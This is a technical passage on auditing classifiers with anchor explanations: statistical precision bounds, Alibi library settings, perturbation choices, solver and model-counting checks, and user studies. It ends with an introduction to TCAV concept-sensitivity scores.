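The bounds rest on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an observed share p is from a supposed true share q:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the true precision were q, the chance of seeing agreement of p or more in n samples would be at most exp(−n × KL(p, q)). Setting this chance equal to δ gives a simplified lower bound, which is the smallest q such that

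KL(p, q) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n.

Suppose the model's answer stays the same on 196 of 200 samples, so p = 0.98. With δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.00/200, or 0.0150. Trying q = 0.946 gives

0.98 ln(0.98/0.946) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.054) ≈ 0.0346 − 0.0199 = 0.0147,

which is just within the limit. The lower bound is therefore about 0.946. This is below 0.95, so the program continues sampling. If it then has agreement on 392 of 400 samples, p is still 0.98 but the limit has halved to 0.0075. The lower bound rises to about 0.958 and the rule passes. A rule with agreement on 180 of 200 samples has an upper bound of about 0.944, so the program can reject it at once.

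A simpler bound, Hoeffding's inequality, does not depend on how close p is to 1. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used it to compare candidates in a forerunner of the method, described in *Nothing Else Matters*. Showing that a rule with 98 per cent agreement has a precision above 0.95 takes about 1,660 samples with Hoeffding's inequality and about 250 with the Kullback–Leibler bound.

The simplified bound assumes a number of samples fixed in advance. A program that checks after every batch gives a poor rule several chances to pass by luck. KL-LUCB corrects for this with a stricter limit when it compares candidates. In Alibi, an open-source library from the software company Seldon, the 3.00 in the calculation above becomes about 13.9 for the first comparison of 12 candidates and grows with every round.

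Rules with precision close to the threshold take many samples to assess. If a rule's true precision is 0.951, the program would typically need more than 280,000 samples to show that it exceeds 0.95. Alibi avoids this by accepting a rule if its observed precision is at least 0.95 and the lower bound on its precision is above 0.90. At Alibi's default δ of 0.1, agreement on 190 of 200 samples is enough, because the lower bound is 0.91. Under the original condition, the program would have to keep sampling.

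### Where the altered inputs come from

Precision and coverage depend on the perturbation distribution as much as on the model, so an auditor needs to know how the program alters each kind of data.

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the columns named in the rule and fill in the rest of the row from a randomly chosen record. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular* shows that Alibi does much the same. It draws a random row from the training data and overwrites only the columns in the rule with values that satisfy the conditions, which can make the row inconsistent. For example, if a rule requires a debt-to-income ratio of about 0.25, Alibi might draw an applicant with an income of 80,000 euros and debts of 60,000 euros, and replace the true ratio of 0.75 with 0.25. It then counts the model's prediction for this impossible application towards the rule's precision.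 Alibi estimates coverage from unaltered rows, so precision and coverage describe different sets of applicants.

Alibi also sorts numerical columns into bins, by default at the quartiles. If the quartiles of income are 25,000, 38,000 and 55,000 euros, a rule for an applicant who earns 40,000 euros can require an income above 38,000 but not above 39,500. If the model's answer changes at 39,500, a short rule may not reach a precision of 95 per cent. An auditor can add more bins, but searches then take longer and the rules are narrower.

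For text, the program keeps the words in the rule and replaces some of the others. Alibi's *Anchors*, the guide to the library's version of the method, lists three ways to replace a word:

- with a placeholder that stands for an unknown word
- with a similar word of the same grammatical type, as Ribeiro and colleagues do
- with a word that a language model considers likely in that position.

Replacing words with a placeholder produces broken sentences unlike those in the classifier's training data. Replacing them with similar words produces more natural sentences, but "bad" may become "good" or "awful", which affects the precision of any rule that leaves "bad" out. A language model fits each replacement to the rest of the sentence but takes the most computing time. The same rule can meet the precision threshold with one method and miss it with another, so a reported precision means little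 unless the auditor also states the method.

Conditions can also refer to grammar. Ribeiro and colleagues explained how a program labels "play" as a noun or a verb. In "I went to a play yesterday", the anchor was that the word before "play" is a determiner, such as "a" or "the", which is a sound reason to call "play" a noun.

A model that answers questions about pictures did worse. It answered "dog" when asked what animal was in a photograph, and the anchor was the word "What". The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and to a nonsensical question about a toenail in a flowchart. An ordinary test would probably miss this because test writers tend to ask sensible questions.

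For images, the program divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It keeps the patches in the rule and covers others with their average colour or with parts of another picture. Ribeiro and colleagues used the second kind of covering to explain why a network classified a photograph as "beagle". The anchor consisted of a few parts of the dog. The network still predicted "beagle" with more than 90 per cent probability when those parts appeared underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body, which shows that it doesn't rely on the dog's legs to recognise a beagle.

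The choice of cover also matters for the skin-lesion classifier. Suppose the anchor for a "malignant" prediction is the strip of image containing the ruler. If the program covered the lesion with flat colour, many of the altered images contained no lesion, but the classifier still had to choose a class. If the program covered the lesion with harmless moles and the answer remained "malignant", the ruler must have outweighed the appearance of a harmless mole, which would be much stronger evidence of a fault.

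Precision also depends on the share of patches that the program covers. In the Alibi guide's example, the program covers half of them, so a lesion that fits in one patch stays visible in about half of the samples. If the classifier's answer never changes while the lesion is visible, a rule with 95 per cent precision could still fail in 10 per cent of the samples where the lesion is covered.

### Settings in current software

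Alibi's default settings differ from those in the 2018 paper. The table compares the paper's settings with those in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_tabular*, the reference page for tabular data, and in the source code.

| Setting | 2018 paper | Alibi library |
|---|---|---|
| Precision threshold | τ = 0.95 | threshold = 0.95 |
| Allowed chance of error | δ = 0.05 | delta = 0.1 |
| Tolerance for comparing candidates | ε = 0.1 | tau = 0.15 |
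| Number of rules in the beam | B = 10 | beam_size = 1 |
| Lower bound needed to pass | above 0.95 | above 0.90, with observed precision of at least 0.95 |

The paper uses τ for the precision threshold, but Alibi uses tau for the tolerance, so an auditor who sets tau = 0.95 in Alibi loosens the comparison between candidates so much that it is almost meaningless. Alibi's default beam size of one also brings back the problem in the made-up run, where the search chose "movie" first and ended with a needlessly narrow rule. For text, according to Seldon's *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_text module*, the search stops by default at the first rule that passes and doesn't look for one with more coverage. An auditor who wants results comparable with the paper's has to change these settings.

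If no candidate rule meets the precision threshold, Alibi logs a warning and returns the best one it found, so the auditor should compare each reported precision with the threshold before calling the rule an anchor. The output also includes the precision after each added condition, along with examples that satisfy the rule but get a different prediction. These counterexamples are often more useful than the rule itself because they show where it fails.

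Very short and very long rules need careful reading. An empty anchor, which has a coverage of 1, means the model gives the same answer to nearly all altered inputs. If a classifier calls 97 per cent of the altered photographs benign, the empty rule can meet the precision threshold for every benign prediction, and the auditor learns only that "benign" is the usual answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained their models for tables on data with equally common classes, which makes empty anchors less likely.

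A rule with many conditions usually means that the input is close to the boundary between two classes. In one example, a model gave a man a 57 per cent probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the anchor needed nine of his twelve recorded characteristics, so it applied to hardly anyone else. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that raising the precision threshold also produced longer anchors with less coverage.

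### Choosing a few rules for many inputs

To understand the model as a whole, an auditor can find anchors for several hundred inputs, but that is more than anyone will read. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a short list with a procedure called submodular pick. It first selects the anchor that applies to the most inputs in a validation set, then repeatedly adds the anchor that applies to the most inputs not yet covered.

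Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 loan applications, rule A applies to 300, rule B to 250 and rule C to 120. Rule B shares 200 of its applications with rule A, and rule C shares none with rule A. After choosing A, the procedure chooses C because it adds 120 applications, while B would add only 50. "Submodular" refers to these diminishing returns, meaning that a rule can never add more to a list than it would have added to a shorter part of that list. Because of this property, choosing the rule that adds the most at each step always covers at least 63 per cent as many inputs as the best possible list of the same length.

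Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts whether people released from prison will be arrested again. A single anchor applied to 4.8 per cent of the test records on average, and ten anchors chosen by submodular pick applied to about 50 per cent. The ten anchors don't show how the model treats the people in the other half of the records. In the 2016 paper, two rules covered 65 per cent of the inputs for a simpler model that predicts income, and two others covered 81 per cent for another simpler model that predicts readmission to hospital.

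The selected rules can also give conflicting predictions for the same person. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports conflicting anchors in all three of the tabular datasets Ribeiro and colleagues used, although they had thought such conflicts unlikely. Submodular pick doesn't work for photographs, because a rule about patches of one image has no clear meaning for another.

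Finding hundreds of anchors takes time. The explanations in the 2018 paper took from a few seconds to a few minutes each, but the models were small by today's standards. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) needed an average of 513 seconds per sentence to explain how Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classified film reviews. At that rate, 1,000 sentences would take almost six days.

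MAnchors saves time by reusing earlier results. When it explains an input from scratch, it stores a fairly general intermediate rule with a precision of about 80 per cent. For a new input, it looks for a similar one in memory and adapts the stored rule by swapping in the closest matching features. If the stored rule is {"best"} and the new sentence is "He was really nice today", the adapted rule might be {"nice"}. The usual search then adds conditions until the rule is precise enough.

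On Llama 3, this cut the average time per sentence from 513 to 59 seconds, so 1,000 sentences would take about 16 hours. For an image classifier and for simpler models of tables and text, such as random forests, the method was between 1.7 and 2.1 times as fast as the original. The rules for Llama 3 became slightly worse, with coverage falling from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rising from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. On a second language model, Gemma 2, the method was 4.6 times as fast in one test, where coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13, and 2.9 times as fast in another.

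These timings may not carry over to an audit. Yu and colleagues report using δ = 0.6 for all their experiments, which by their definition requires only 40 per cent confidence that a rule meets the threshold. The original paper used 95 per cent, or δ = 0.05, which needs about six times as many samples as δ = 0.6 under the simplified bound. The memory also makes each result depend on which inputs the program explained earlier. A second auditor who runs the same inputs in a different order may get different rules, so the first auditor should record the order.

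For tables, *ReasonX* fits a decision tree to the model's behaviour and reads the rules off the tree. This was ten to a hundred times faster than searching for anchors, and in its tests the rules also had higher precision and coverage. But it sometimes returns no rule, because the tree can't classify the input with enough confidence. An auditor could use it to scan a large dataset and then search for anchors on the predictions that look suspicious.

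### Reading a rule that mentions race

The model of repeat arrests produced the most troubling rule in the 2018 paper. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it, a combination of 400 decision trees, on records of people released from prison in North Carolina in 1978 and 1980. For one man, the anchor was:

IF male, black, 1 to 5 prior convictions, not married, and crime not against property, THEN predict "re-arrested".

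They concluded that the model would be unfair if a court used it for bail decisions, because race and sex appear prominently in its anchors. The rule is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that race caused the prediction. It gives conditions under which the prediction stays the same when other features change, but it doesn't show what the model would predict for a white man with the same record.

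Race probably has some effect on the model's predictions, because if the other four conditions had been enough, the search would have preferred the shorter rule, which has more coverage. The effect may still be small, and the published rule would be the same if it were large. Suppose the rule has a precision of 96 per cent, and half of the sampled records that meet the other four conditions belong to black men. If the model also predicts "re-arrested" for 92 per cent of the other half, the rule without race has a precision of 94 per cent and narrowly misses the precision threshold. The search would then add race even though the model treats the two groups almost alike. If the model predicts "re-arrested" for only 30 per cent of the other half, the precision without race is 63 per cent, and race makes a large difference to the predictions.

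The condition could also be in the rule by accident. A search with a narrow beam may never have tried the other four conditions together, or an unlucky sample may have made the shorter rule look less precise than it was. The auditor should measure the shorter rule's precision directly, with plenty of samples, and repeat the search with different random seeds.

The most informative next step is to change only the race entry. The auditor takes real records that meet all five conditions, changes "black" to "white" in each, and counts how many predictions change. If even one does, the claim that the model ignores race is false, just as one adversarial example refutes a claim of robustness. The count also shows how much race matters, since 240 changes in 400 records would indicate a much larger effect than 12. To learn whether race made the difference for the man in the example, the auditor changes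 the race entry in that man's record. The same test works for sex.

This test measures only the effect of the race column. If the police arrested black men more readily for the same conduct, the number of prior convictions would depend partly on race, and so would the predictions, even if the model had no race column. A count of zero would therefore not show that the model is fair.

To judge fairness, the auditor also needs to know whether these people were arrested again, which an anchor search never uses. The auditor can then, for example, take the people who were not arrested again and compare how often the model predicted "re-arrested" for black people and for white people. If the rates differ widely, a court has reason to reject the model, whether or not race appears in any anchor.

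## How far an anchor rule can be relied on

An anchor guarantees only average agreement under the perturbation distribution, even though it reads like a firm rule. The search can also accept a rule whose agreement is below the threshold. With δ = 0.05, 500 anchors could include about 25 such rules.

A rule's exceptions may also all come from one group. Suppose a rule predicts that the model will refuse a loan, and the model approves 50 of the 1,000 altered applications the rule applies to. If those 50 are the only ones from applicants over 70, the rule has a precision of 95 per cent but is wrong about everyone in that group.

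### Searching inside a rule for exceptions

A rule with a precision of 95 per cent can contain adversarial examples, and an auditor can look for them. The auditor fixes the features in the rule and searches for an input z with

A(z) = 1 and f(z) ≠ f(x).

For a photograph, PGD works as before but leaves the patches in the rule unchanged. For a table, the constrained search changes only the columns outside the rule. If either search finds even one input with a different prediction, the rule doesn't guarantee the prediction, but it can still have a precision of 95 per cent, which allows for exceptions.

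The auditor has to decide which changes to an input count against the rule. Ordinary networks have almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, so a search for faint noise that changes the prediction will often succeed whatever the rule is, and its success tells the auditor little about the rule. A real record that meets the rule but gets a different prediction is much more informative.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, give a small example. Their model sorts animals into seven classes and asks one question per class. For a pit viper, the anchor was:

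IF no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins, THEN predict "reptile".

The same dataset contains a toad that meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The "reptile" score is 0.0290 for venomous animals and −0.0445 for others. The "amphibian" score is −0.0547 for animals with a tail and 0.0079 for those without. The pit viper has both features and the toad has neither, but the rule doesn't include them.

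The model never uses hair or teeth, although both appear in the rule, so a feature's presence in an anchor doesn't prove that the model uses it. Likewise, the rule about re-arrest that mentioned race doesn't prove that the model behind it uses race.

### How well anchors hold on unseen records

Ribeiro and colleagues checked anchors on real records as well as altered ones. On each of three datasets, covering income, repeat arrests and bad loans, they trained three models: a linear model (logistic regression), 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. They found an anchor for every record in a validation set and applied each anchor to all the records in a separate test set.

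Across the nine models, the anchors' average precision ranged from 93.4 to 99.7 per cent, and their average coverage from 1.1 to 28.6 per cent. The neural network for repeat arrests had the lowest average on both measures, and a typical anchor for it would apply to about 11 records in 1,000. Two models, both for repeat arrests, had average precision below the 95 per cent threshold used in the search. A rule that meets the threshold on altered records can therefore do slightly worse on real ones.

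When the researchers applied LIME's linear explanations to every test record, average precision was only 65.7 to 81.0 per cent. They then let LIME skip uncertain records, choosing a cut-off that made its precision match that of the anchors. With this cut-off, LIME covered more records than anchors for five of the nine models. No real user could choose the cut-off this way, because it requires knowing the model's answers on the test set.

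### Whether anchors help people predict a model

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students saw some of a model's predictions, then one or two explanations, and had to predict the model's answers for new inputs. They could choose "I don't know" and were told to answer only when very confident. Precision is the share of their answers that were correct, and perceived coverage is the share of inputs they answered. Each cell below gives the figure for anchors first and LIME second.

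| Task and number of explanations | Precision (%) | Perceived coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 100.0 / 68.3 | 43.1 / 89.2 | 13.0 / 28.5 |
| Income, two | 87.4 / 89.9 | 62.3 / 78.5 | 10.5 / 37.8 |
| Repeat arrests, one | 97.8 / 98.1 | 24.6 / 55.4 | 14.4 / 24.6 |
| Repeat arrests, two | 95.8 / 72.9 | 45.4 / 63.1 | 19.2 / 24.4 |
| Questions about picture 1, one | 93.0 / 57.5 | 31.9 / 71.5 | 5.4 / 8.6 |
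| Questions about picture 2, one | 98.9 / 76.3 | 27.3 / 54.2 | 3.7 / 11.1 |

Students were faster with anchors than with LIME in every condition, and usually more precise. They were slightly more precise with LIME in two conditions, including the income task with two explanations, where their precision was 89.9 per cent with LIME and 87.4 per cent with anchors.

The students who saw anchors also answered far less often. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives a rough estimate of the share of all inputs that students predicted correctly, and this share is higher for LIME in all six conditions. For income with one explanation, it is about 61 per cent for LIME and 43 per cent for anchors. But the students with LIME also predicted about 28 per cent of the inputs incorrectly, while those with anchors made no errors. Anchors mainly helped people recognise when they didn't know what the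 model would do, which can keep an auditor from drawing false conclusions but doesn't mean the auditor understands more of the model.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a stricter design. Their 32 undergraduates had to predict the model's answer for every input and could not abstain. Half of the model's answers were wrong, so guessing the true label didn't help. The researchers measured improvement by comparing the students' predictions before and after they saw explanations. In the forward simulation test, students studied explained examples and then predicted the model's answers for new inputs. In the counterfactual simulation test, they saw an input, the model's answer and an explanation, and then predicted the answer for an edited version of that input.

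With anchors, accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points on income records, with a margin of error of 8.6 points, and by 1.7 points on film reviews, with a margin of 9.4. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. LIME raised accuracy on income records by 11.3 points, with a margin of 8.8, which was the only clear improvement for either method. The margins are too wide to rule out a useful effect of anchors. Hase and Bansal say the results might have been better if they had selected anchors by coverage, as submodular pick does.

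One of their examples shows why an anchor can fail to help. A model rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review called the film "teary" instead and changed a few other words, so the anchor no longer applied and gave the students no information about the new prediction, which was negative. Working out what would change an answer requires knowing which features are necessary, and an anchor gives only sufficient ones.

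People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such tests. In the 2018 study, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that the explanations students rated highly were the ones that helped them predict. Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants because studies with people are hard to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can answer without using the explanations. If a language model can guess the classifier's answer from the input alone, its success doesn't show whether the anchor was useful.

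### Checking rules with a solver

For some models, a solver can prove that a rule has no exceptions, which sampling can't do. Ignatiev and colleagues wrote boosted trees as a set of constraints, in which each question in a tree is a true-or-false variable and the score for a class is the sum of the numbers its trees contribute. As in exact verification of robustness, the solver then either finds an input that meets the rule but gets a different prediction or proves that none exists.

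They trained a model with 50 trees per class on each of five datasets and checked an anchor for every distinct record. The table gives the share of anchors with at least one counterexample, and the average number of conditions in anchors and in rules that the solver proved to have no exceptions.

| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | Conditions in an anchor | Conditions in a proved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
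| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Bad loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Repeat arrests | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These rates are compatible with the sampling guarantee. A rule that leaves eight columns free, each with four possible values, applies to 4⁸, or 65,536, possible inputs. If the model gives a different answer for just one of them, the solver finds it and the rule counts as incorrect, even though its precision is above 99.99 per cent when all the inputs are equally likely. The solver may also return a combination that no real person has, such as a husband who has never married. The 99.7 per cent for German credit therefore shows that almost none of the anchors there hold for every possible input, but not how often they would mislead anyone.

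Counting the exceptions comes closer to answering that question. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did this for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1, so that a logical formula can describe the whole network. They computed

precision = (inputs that meet the rule and get the same prediction) / (inputs that meet the rule),

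with every possible input counted once. They used the datasets on income, bad loans and repeat arrests, and explained 300 predictions from each. The anchor software reported an average precision of about 0.99. The counted precision was lower by an average of 0.13 for loans, 0.25 for repeat arrests and 0.34 for income. They reported these average gaps rather than a share of incorrect rules.

The difference between the sampled and counted precision comes largely from the perturbation distribution. Suppose the only free column is the country of birth, with ten possible values, and 90 per cent of the records say "United States". The model always gives the same answer for those records, and gives it for half of the inputs from each of the other nine countries. Sampling from the records gives a precision of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Counting weights each country equally, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5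 = 0.55. The sampled figure is the better guide if the model will be used on people like those in the data. A large gap between the two means the rule may fail if the population changes.

Narodytska and colleagues also repeated the count using only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the columns outside the rule. The gap fell from 0.34 to 0.20 for income, but only from 0.25 to 0.21 for repeat arrests. Many of the exceptions for repeat arrests were therefore fairly close to the person whose prediction the rule was supposed to explain.

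Exact counting was too slow even for these small networks, which had about 25 units per layer, so the researchers used an approximate method. The program adds random constraints that each remove about half of the remaining solutions, until few enough are left to count. If 37 remain after 20 halvings, the estimate is 37 × 2²⁰, or about 39 million. At their settings, the method guarantees only that the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count, with 80 per cent confidence. But earlier tests found a typical error of about 4 per cent. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a faster counter for such networks and a separate program that checks a certificate for the result. A second auditor could use that program to verify the count.

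### Rules with a proof

A solver can also produce a rule with no exceptions. It starts with all the features of the input and goes through them one at a time, dropping a feature only if it can prove that the prediction stays the same without it. For a bear, the small animal model needs only one condition, that the animal gives milk, because this raises the "mammal" score to 0.3615 and no other class can exceed 0.2853. For the pit viper, the proved rule has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Under these conditions the "reptile" score is at least −0.0445, even for a snake without venom, and every other score is at most −0.0537.

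The procedure calls the solver once per feature and produces a rule from which no condition can be dropped. A shorter rule with different conditions may still exist, but finding the shortest one is much harder. On the German credit dataset, Ignatiev and colleagues took an average of 8.3 seconds to repair an anchor and 63 seconds to find the shortest proved rule. On the other four datasets, both took less than two seconds.

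The auditor also needs the full model in a form the solver can handle, a requirement that Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) state in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. An auditor who can only send queries can't obtain such a proof. The proved rules are also longer. For German credit, they use an average of nine of the 21 columns, which is a lot for a loan applicant to take in. Constraints that exclude impossible inputs could shorten the rules, because the solver would no longer have to rule out exceptions among those inputs.

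For larger neural networks, it is hard even to check whether a given set of features is sufficient, so researchers often test a weaker claim. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of claim. A set of features S is a robust sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same for every change to the other features, either without limit or within a distance ε of the original input. S is a baseline sufficient reason if the prediction stays the same when the other features take one fixed set of values, such as those of a plain grey image.

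The auditor can check a baseline reason by running the model once, but the result covers only that baseline. A robust sufficient reason, which lets the unfixed features change by up to ε, resembles a certificate. If a photograph already has a certificate for ε, no features need to be fixed, and the empty set is a robust sufficient reason. A proved explanation for a very small ε can therefore be short just because the features could barely change, so the auditor should report ε along with the rule.

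*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the time needed to prove that a set of features is sufficient by merging similar units into a smaller network and tracking the error this introduces. If the set is provably sufficient for the smaller network with that error included, it is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program can restore some units and try again. Proof time depends mainly on how many units remain, so the method saves the most time when a heavily reduced network is enough for the proof.

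### What anchors pick out in text

An auditor can test an explanation method by applying it to a model whose workings are already known. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) did this mathematically for anchors on text. They studied a version of the method that examines every possible rule, applied to classifiers that count words and give more weight to those found in fewer documents. The method replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder half the time.

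Some results support relying on anchors. If the classifier ignores a word, the word never appears in the anchor. For a linear classifier, the anchor consists of the words with the largest positive coefficients once each coefficient is multiplied by the word's rarity weight. In experiments with neural networks, anchors similarly contained the words with the largest rarity-weighted gradients. An auditor who has the gradients can compare them with the anchor and investigate if the two disagree.

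However, an anchor can omit a decisive word that occurs many times. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive only if it contains both "friendly" and "great", and one review contains "friendly" once and "great" five times. The program replaces each "great" separately, so at least one survives with probability

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.969.

The rule {"friendly"} therefore has a precision of 96.9 per cent, and the search accepts it without "great", even though the classifier needs both words. If the program removed all occurrences of "great" at once, as LIME does, the rule's precision would fall to 50 per cent and the search would have to add "great" to the rule.

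### Common weaknesses and their remedies

Unrealistic samples can fool a classifier, and Lopardo and colleagues point out that sentences full of placeholders can do so. For text, a language model can choose more realistic replacement words. For tables, an auditor can borrow a method from astronomy. In *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes*, Pasquato, Trevisan and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on simulated star clusters and used anchors to explain its predictions. They also estimated how common clusters like each real one were in the training data, and flagged the unusual ones. An auditor could score altered records in the same way, discard the least plausible and recompute the rule's precision.

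Testing the rule on real records that the search didn't use is simpler, though few records may meet the rule. If 60 do and the model gives the same answer for 59 of them, the simplified lower bound on precision is about 0.91. The auditor should report both this figure and the one from altered inputs, and explain how the inputs were altered. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also want users of methods like LIME to disclose how they alter inputs.

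Fixed bins can hide the value at which a model's answer changes. Lopardo and colleagues point to two alternatives. Delaunay and colleagues choose the smallest number of intervals that separates records of different classes, so the boundaries depend on the data instead of quartiles. Amoukou and Brunel develop a similar kind of rule that handles continuous numbers directly.

Two runs on the same input can produce different rules, because the search relies on random samples. According to Lopardo and colleagues, the exhaustive search is stable with a threshold of 95 per cent if the best rule has a precision of at least 98.75 per cent, every other passing rule of the same length has a precision of at most 96.25 per cent, and every estimate is accurate to within 1.25 points. The program must also raise the threshold by the size of the largest error. When the precisions of two rules are closer than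 this, chance may decide which rule the search returns. The auditor should repeat the search with, for example, 20 random seeds, list every rule that appears, and measure each one on the same large new sample. If two rules pass, both are valid explanations, and reporting only one would give a false impression of what the prediction depends on.

Stability can also mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) measures this by dividing the difference between two explanations by the difference between their inputs and taking the largest result among an input's neighbours. Bins can make this figure high for anchors. With a bin boundary at 38,000 euros, applicants who earn 37,900 and 38,100 euros can get rules with different income conditions even if the model treats them alike.

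When two anchors with opposite predictions apply to the same person, at least one of them is wrong about that person. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising the precision threshold. An auditor can also check the claimed precisions by counting the records to which both rules apply. Suppose one rule applies to 300 real records and the other to 200, and both have a precision of at least 95 per cent on those records. They can be wrong about at most 15 and 10 records, so they can overlap on at most 25. If they overlap on 60, at least one of them has a lower precision than claimed.

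Long rules are hard to interpret. For the man with a 57 per cent probability of earning more than 50,000 dollars, the rule's nine conditions left out only his type of employer, his capital gains and his working hours. Because the rule included nearly everything, an auditor can infer little about discrimination from the presence of race and sex. Ribeiro and colleagues say that LIME may be more useful for a prediction this close to the decision boundary, although people may still apply its weights to the wrong cases. The auditor can also change one column at a time and list the changes that reverse the prediction, which shows directly how fragile the prediction is.

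## Measuring a model's sensitivity to a concept

An anchor for a photograph refers only to patches of that photograph, so an auditor can't use it to find out whether a classifier responds to rulers in general. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV to measure how sensitive a model's predictions are to a concept across a whole class. The model doesn't have to be retrained, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its labels or appear in its training data.

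### Finding the direction of a concept

Suppose a developer claims that the skin-lesion classifier doesn't use rulers to recognise melanomas. The concept, C, is "ruler" and the class, k, is "malignant". The auditor collects a probe set of, say, 120 photographs with a ruler and 120 without, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer, l. In an image network, the activations usually form a stack of grids, which the auditor unrolls into a single list. A layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives 100,352 activations per photograph.

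The auditor then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups by their activations. This classifier is separate from the model under audit and much simpler, with one weight per activation and a constant. If the layer had only two activations, a₁ and a₂, the linear classifier might label a photograph "ruler" whenever 3a₁ + 4a₂ is above 10. It would then give that label to a photograph with activations (3, 2), where the sum is 17, but not to one with activations (1, 1), where the sum is 7.

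The line 3a₁ + 4a₂ = 10 separates the two answers. The weights (3, 4) form its normal, an arrow at right angles to the line that points to the "ruler" side. Dividing the normal by its length, 5, gives the concept activation vector (CAV), (0.6, 0.8).

The CAV's meaning depends on the examples without the concept. For the skin-lesion classifier, photographs of lesions without rulers are a better choice than the random images Kim and colleagues mostly describe. If the examples were random pictures of cars and landscapes, the linear classifier could separate the groups by detecting skin, and the "ruler" CAV would partly mean "close-up of skin". Both groups should also contain the same share of cancers. Clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, so otherwise the CAV could partly mean "melanoma", and a step along it would rightly raise the malignant score.

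### Sensitivity and the TCAV score

Write f_l(x) for the activations that an input x produces at layer l, h_{l,k} for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class k, and v for the CAV. The model's sensitivity to the concept on that input is

S(x) = lim_{ε→0} [h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + εv) − h_{l,k}(f_l(x))] / ε = ∇h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) · v.

Here ε is the length of a small step, not a perturbation budget. The right-hand side gives the practical recipe, which is to take the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's activations, multiply each entry by the matching entry of the CAV, and add up the results. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

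TCAV = |{x in X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|,

where X_k is the set of inputs labelled k and the vertical bars count the members of a set.

Take four photographs of melanomas and the CAV (0.6, 0.8).

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (−2, 1) | −1.2 + 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 | 0.14 |

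Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A score near 1 means a small step towards "ruler" raises the malignant logit for almost every melanoma, and a score near 0 means it lowers the logit for almost every one. Near 0.5, the concept has no consistent effect. A score of 0.75 doesn't mean rulers account for three quarters of the model's decision, or that three quarters of the photographs contain one. A photograph without a ruler can have a positive sensitivity, because sensitivity measures how the logit would change if the photograph's activations moved slightly towards "ruler".

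### What the sign leaves out

Photographs 2 and 4 count equally towards the score, although the sensitivity of photograph 2 is ten times as large. Sensitivities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and −5 would also give a score of 0.75, even though the one large effect goes the other way. Kim and colleagues noted that a different measure could take size into account. An auditor can report the average sensitivity next to the score. The average is 0.385 in the table and about −1.25 in the second case. Using only the sign has the advantage that the score doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 would multiply every sensitivity by 100 and leave the TCAV score unchanged.

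A slightly different CAV can reverse the sign of a sensitivity that is close to zero. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. It estimates the standard deviation that each sensitivity would have across new probe sets, divides the sensitivity by it, and applies Φ, the standard normal distribution function. Under the paper's assumptions, the result is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the CAV that the auditor found. If the standard deviation were 0.2 for all four photographs, the votes would be 0.98, 1.00, 0.02 and 0.76, with an average of 0.69. Photograph 4 would then count as 0.76 of a vote instead of a full one.

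### Testing a score against chance

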